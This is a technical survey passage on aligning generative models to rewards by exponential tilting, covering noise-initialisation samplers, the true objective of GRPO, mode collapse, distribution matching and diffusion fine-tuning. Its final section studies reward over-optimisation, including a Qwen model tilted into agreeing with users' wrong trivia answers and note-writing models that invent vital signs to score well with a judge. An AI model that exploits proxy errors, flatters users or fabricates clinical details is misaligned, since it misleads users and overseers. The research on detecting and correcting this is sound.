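A population can also fail at the start. If one starting noise in a thousand leads to an image with the requested layout, 500 random starts have a 61% chance of including none. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore uses Markov chains to choose the starting noise before running SMC. Its method, PATHS, tilts the noise distribution by exp(β r), with r evaluated at the predicted clean image. A single chain may get stuck at a mediocre layout, so PATHS runs four, dividing the reward by a different temperature in each. The hot chains move freely, and occasional swaps pass the high-reward noises they find to the cold chain, which has the correct target.

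The starting noise matters more in few-step models than in samplers with many noisy steps. Oh and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell, a few-step model, and gave every method 1,000 reward evaluations per run. The table shows the average error when the prompt specified a number of objects.

| Method | Complex prompts | Simple prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TDS, random starts | 3.25 | 1.31 |
| TDS with gradually increasing reward, random starts | 3.11 | 0.90 |
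| Ψ-Sampler, chains without swaps | 4.18 | 0.64 |
| Best of four chains without swaps | 2.46 | 0.76 |
| PATHS | 1.73 | 0.96 |

PATHS helps on complex prompts, where many arrangements compete, but on simple prompts the chains without swaps make smaller errors. The counting network that measured these errors also supplied the reward, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its mistakes. On the complex prompts, PATHS also scored higher on a separate measure of agreement with the prompt, at 0.66 compared with 0.55 for TDS. On 20 complex layout prompts, PATHS placed objects no more accurately than TDS. The average overlap with the requested boxes was 0.27 for PATHS and 0.29 for TDS, although the PATHS images scored higher on ImageReward.

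## Training the tilt into the model

Training the tilt into the model takes extra work once, rather than for every output as a particle sampler does. If a developer could train the model until its own distribution was the exponential tilt, each ordinary draw would be an exact sample from it and take no more computation than before.

The usual way to train the tilt into a model is reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The KL-regularised version maximises J, whose only optimum is the exponential tilt, so a sufficiently flexible model trained for long enough should learn to sample from it. In practice, training may stop before reaching that optimum, or the model may end up producing only some of the good outputs. Some popular algorithms also don't optimise J.

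### What a high J can hide

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study a learner that has to discover the reward as it samples. They score it by its shortfall in J, which for a trained model q is KL(q‖π)/β. When the tilt is strong, this score only lightly penalizes a model for missing part of the target. Suppose the target consists of two equally likely groups of good outputs, and the model has learned only one. KL(q‖π) is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, so at β = 10, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is only 0.07. Missing a group with a 1% share would give a shortfall of 0.001. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖q), would be infinite in both cases.

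*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the conventional explanation for lost variety. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖π), which tends to concentrate q on one peak of the target π. Minimising KL(π‖q) would favour covering every peak, but it requires samples from π. Textbook examples of concentration on one peak use a model too simple to represent the whole target. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows that even a model that can represent the whole target may move its probability to a few of the target's categories within a few gradient steps. More training may not restore the other categories, because the model learns only from outputs it still produces.

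### Collapse by design?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the target distribution instead. The exponential tilt keeps the base odds between outputs with equal rewards, so if the base model makes one correct solution 100 times as likely as another, no β will change that ratio. If the rewards differ slightly, a strong tilt magnifies the difference. For example, at β = 50, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. They conclude that in common settings the target concentrates most of its probability in a few regions, whichever direction of KL divergence the penalty uses. Their method, MARA, defines a new target with several modes.

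Other papers explain collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every output some probability, the optimum of J does too, and concludes that collapse is impossible. That theorem is compatible with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, because an output can have a nonzero probability and still almost never be sampled. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising the mean reward and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two equally good solutions become equally likely whatever the base model preferred. Like MARA, this method replaces the tilt with another target.

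The tilt can therefore lack variety because the base model lacked it, but this doesn't explain why training would make correct answers less varied than before. For example, a base model might be wrong 79.8% of the time, use a common correct method 20% of the time and use a rare correct method 0.2% of the time. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and β = 10, the exact tilt is almost always correct and uses the rare method 1% of the time, five times as often as the base model. With such a reward, the tilt also can't lower the chance that a batch of answers includes a correct one. If training lowers that chance on the training problems, the trained model is not the tilt.

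### What GRPO optimises

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt it draws a group of G outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is an output's advantage. The objective also contains a penalty of

(p(x)/q(x) − log(p(x)/q(x)) − 1) / β

for each sampled output, where p is the base model and q the model in training.

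Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this procedure comes to rest. The penalty's average value is KL(q‖p)/β, as its designers intended. But the algorithm differentiates the formula while holding the sampled outputs fixed, and the resulting gradient is that of KL(p‖q)/β, with the two models exchanged. Where training comes to rest, every output with non-zero probability satisfies

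q(x) = p(x) / (1 − β · (a(x) − ā)),

where a(x) is the expected advantage of x in a group drawn from q, and ā is the average of a(x) under q. For small differences in advantage this is close to an exponential tilt. When β times the difference is 0.9, however, the formula multiplies the base probability by 10, whereas the exponential would multiply it by 2.5. At −9 it multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.0001, so bad outputs survive much longer.

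When there are only two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation exactly. The table gives the probability of the correct answer at β = 2, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other.

| Base model | Exponential tilt | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 81% | 95% |
| 10% | 45% | 59% | 84% |
| 1% | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% | 80% |

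GRPO rescales the rewards, so the columns don't compare equal strengths. But the effect of the base model also differs in kind. An answer that was very rare under the base model stays rare under the tilt, whereas GRPO gives it at least half of the probability, provided the base model could produce it at all. This difference comes from the exchanged penalty, KL(p‖q) in place of KL(q‖p). When half of the probability moves to a rare answer, KL(p‖q) is about 0.7 nats however rare the answer was, but KL(q‖p) keeps rising with rarity and is about 6 nats for an answer with a base probability of one in a million. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further, because the rewards in a group vary less as the model becomes more consistent.

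The default penalty in Hugging Face's TRL training library corresponds to β = 25. At that setting, the formulas give the correct answer at least 96% of the probability with groups of two and 99.8% with very large groups. Real training may never reach these levels, because the analysis ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update and assumes the probabilities for each prompt can be set freely and separately. It also averages over all possible groups, whereas a real run can't reinforce a one-in-a-million answer until it samples one.

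The altered objective doesn't explain lost variety among correct answers either. Outputs with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the formula multiplies their base probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratios between them unchanged, as the tilt does.

Two changes would restore the tilt. The first is to multiply each penalty by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one, which gives the gradient of KL(q‖p). The second is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the first term a plain mean reward. With both changes, the algebra gives an exponential tilt of strength β(1 − 1/G). For groups of eight, this is 12.5% weaker than intended. The first change alone can leave the objective with two different optima when groups are large.

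### Setting the proportions of many outputs

A reward usually scores one output at a time. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) also set requirements for the outputs as a whole, for example that half of all generated biographies should be about women. They choose the distribution closest to the base model in KL divergence among those with the required frequencies. This distribution is again an exponential tilt of the base model, with one strength for each attribute.

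For a single yes-or-no attribute, the strength β is easy to find, because the tilt multiplies the odds of the attribute by exp(β). Raising its frequency from 10% to 50% means raising the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase, so β = log 9, or about 2.2. Several attributes can overlap, so their strengths must be found together. Khalifa and colleagues draw a batch from the base model, weight each text by its tilt, and adjust the strengths until the weighted frequencies are close to their targets.

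One method trains a model q to match the tilted distribution π by minimising KL(π‖q), which penalises q for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under π. Samples from π are unavailable, so the method draws samples from another model, initially the base model, and applies importance weights to them. Whenever q gets closer to π than the current sampling model is, q replaces that model as the source of samples.

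Their test used a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. Moving that to 50% takes β = 2.5.

| Requirements | Attribute | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions together | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
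| Half women, all in sports | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Half women, all in science | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

Training accurately reduced the frequency of common attributes but fell well short when it had to make a rare one common. Some of the shortfall may come from the strengths β. The search for them stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points for a single attribute, so a search that started from the base frequency could have stopped near 40%.

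The same paper gives direct evidence that KL-regularised training can miss the tilt. When Khalifa and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to train a model to write very positive text, it produced the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. Every text that passed the classifier received the same reward, so the exact tilt would produce this sentence that often only if it made up a similar share of the base model's very positive texts. Each example they list from their distribution-matching model occurred only once. Across 17 such tests, distribution matching also came closest to the target in KL(π‖q), although PPO achieved slightly higher reward.

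A developer could instead reward the frequency f directly, for instance by subtracting (f − 0.5)² from the objective while keeping the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the optimum is still a tilt, but the reward for each output now depends on f, so the developer has to solve for the tilt and the frequency together. Starting from 10%, the frequency settles at 41% for β = 10 and at 49% for β = 100. Fixing the frequency first and then solving for β avoids this shortfall.

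### The starting noise in diffusion models

Training a diffusion model on J raises a problem that language models don't have. The natural penalty compares whole denoising paths, since the probability of a finished image alone is hard to compute. Training can change the steps of a path, but the sampler still draws the starting noise x₀ from the same Gaussian as before. The best the model can do is to tilt the outcomes separately for each x₀, which divides by h(x₀), the expected weight from that start, where the true tilt divides by Z. The produced density is therefore

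p(x) · w(x) · E[1/h(x₀) | x].

Suppose two starts are equally likely, and one leads to a good image 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time. Good images have weight 9 and the rest have weight 1, so 90% of images in the target distribution are good. Tilting each start separately raises the two rates to 50% and 98.8%, which average 74%, well below the target. The second start would also be more common in the target, but training can't change how often each start is drawn. If the starting noise determined the image completely, tilting each start separately would give back the base distribution.

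The bias disappears if the finished image is independent of x₀, because h(x₀) then equals Z for every x₀. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) achieves this with what it calls a memoryless noise schedule. For the flow models in the section on reward guidance, where xₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · image, the sampler must add fresh noise with variance 2(1 − t)/t per unit of time. This variance grows without limit near t = 0, and the early noise erases x₀. With this schedule, sampling exactly reverses a process that shrinks an image to t times its value while adding noise. None of the image remains at t = 0, so x₀ and the finished image are independent.

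The method follows a sampled path backwards from the finished image, calculating how a change at each point would affect the reward. It then fits the model's correction to these values by least squares. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that the backward calculation leaves out terms involving derivatives of the correction itself. The result is no longer the true gradient along the path, but the optimum stays the same and each update takes less computation. The paper also derives a version for other noise schedules, but the guarantee of reaching the tilt holds only for the memoryless schedule.

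### Tilt Matching and reweighted data

*Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) increases the tilt in small steps. A flow model's velocity at xₜ is the average of (image − noise) over all the image–noise pairs that could have produced xₜ. The tilt weights each pair in proportion to exp(β r), where r is the reward. The derivative of the velocity with respect to β is then the covariance, given xₜ, between (image − noise) and r.

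Each round draws images from the current model, scores them, mixes them with fresh noise and fits the updated velocity by regression. The method needs only the reward's value, so the reward can be any program. It also has no starting-noise bias, because it pairs every image with independent noise.

In a simple example, images are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the tilt gives +1 three times the weight. At xₜ = 0 and t = 0.5, the two possible velocities are −2 and +2, so the base velocity is 0 and the tilted one is 1. A single full step using the covariance at β = 0 gives 1.10, and smaller steps reduce this error. The implicit version of the method removes the error by fitting an equation that the exact new velocity satisfies for any step size, and here it gives exactly 1. Regression errors remain and can build up from round to round. Potaptchik and colleagues suggest correcting them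 with importance weights or Markov chain steps.

They report the best results so far among diffusion-based samplers on Lennard-Jones systems, a standard test in which particles attract at a distance and repel when close. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method was competitive with other ways of fine-tuning, without multiplying the reward by an extra factor. The particle test is a better check of fidelity because its target density is known up to the normaliser.

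Someone who has the original data can skip the base model and train on reweighted data. Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions*, give each data point a weight exp(β r), resample in proportion to the weights and train an ordinary diffusion model on the result. For bounded data in one dimension, they prove that no other estimate of the tilted distribution does better in the worst case than the reweighted data as the data set grows. They also bound the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted data and the tilted distribution. The bound shrinks with more data at the same rate as for data drawn directly from the tilted distribution, but its constants grow exponentially with the strength of the tilt.

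The growth occurs because increasing β concentrates the weight on fewer data points. If the data are standard Gaussian numbers and the reward is the number itself, 10,000 data points have an effective sample size of about 3,700 at β = 1 and about 1 at β = 3. A network trained on the resampled data at β = 3 would be trained mostly on copies of a few extreme points. Tilt Matching draws new samples after every small increase in β, so the original data don't need to contain the outputs that dominate the final target.

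### When the reward is only a proxy

Even an exact tilt reproduces the flaws of a proxy reward, such as the score of a network trained on human ratings. As β increases, mean quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and the proxy under the tilted distribution. A proxy's scores can match human judgement well on ordinary outputs but diverge from it on the unusual outputs that score highest. Mean quality then rises at first and falls once those outputs dominate the samples. Leo Gao and colleagues documented this over-optimisation in 2022 by measuring how the true reward declined as they optimised a model harder against a learned proxy.

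A KL penalty doesn't always stop a model from exploiting errors in the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in 2024 that it fails when those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a Gaussian. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², and errors are unrelated to quality. A model that behaves like the base model 99% of the time, and otherwise samples outputs with errors above 10,000, gains at least 100 in mean proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.01 × log(10⁸), or 0.18 nats. With a threshold of a million and a share of 0.1%, the gain is at least 1,000 and the KL divergence is at most 0.03 nats. Quality doesn't improve in either case. Here the normaliser Z is infinite, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist.

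If quality and error are instead independent and Gaussian, tilting by their sum raises the mean quality in proportion to β without limit. Rewards on a fixed scale can't have infinite tails, but they can still overrate rare outputs badly enough for a strong tilt to make them much more likely.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show this with the tilt computed exactly. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Without tilting, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The proxy was a judge prompted to reward agreement with the user. Tilting towards it at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%.

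Their remedy is to correct the judge with a small number of expert labels before training. Labels on the base model's outputs help little, because the base model rarely produces the outputs that the judge overrates. Envelope sampling therefore considers every reward within a set distance of the judge's and finds, for each output, the highest probability that any of the resulting tilts would give it. It draws outputs for labelling in proportion to these maxima. After 256 labels on trivia answers, the error rate was 2.1% with envelope sampling and still above 33% with labels on the base model's outputs. Collecting a label for each of the 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the base model.

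In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes that invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another language model rewrote the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the Qwen model against the new judge.

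| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting point. The reference scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra, so the experiment doesn't show what physicians would think of the notes. The theory behind the method also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which users usually can't check.

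Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the benefit of a proxy before anyone optimises it. For a tilt at a small KL divergence d from the base distribution, they show that human-rated quality improves by about

A√d + Bd.

A is √2 times the covariance between quality and proxy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. B describes how the gain starts to curve, and a negative B means the gain is levelling off. If the correlation is 0.5 and B is zero, a divergence of 0.1 nats improves quality by 0.22 standard deviations.

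Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in several sets of human-rated text and predicted the gains on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. More flexible curve-fitting methods did about as well given the same information. The tests went no further than 0.1 nats from the base model, but even best-of-2 with a continuous reward moves 0.19 nats. Choi and colleagues also warn that a negative B doesn't predict an eventual decline.

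They also trained a language model with direct preference optimisation to see whether training follows the curve in practice. The trained model achieved about half the gain of the exact tilt at the same KL divergence. This figure is rough because the experiment used three training runs and a reward model in place of human raters. The exact tilt has the highest mean proxy reward possible at a given divergence, but they measured the gain with a different score. The shortfall may therefore reflect imperfect optimisation, a change in which high-scoring outputs the model prefers, or both.
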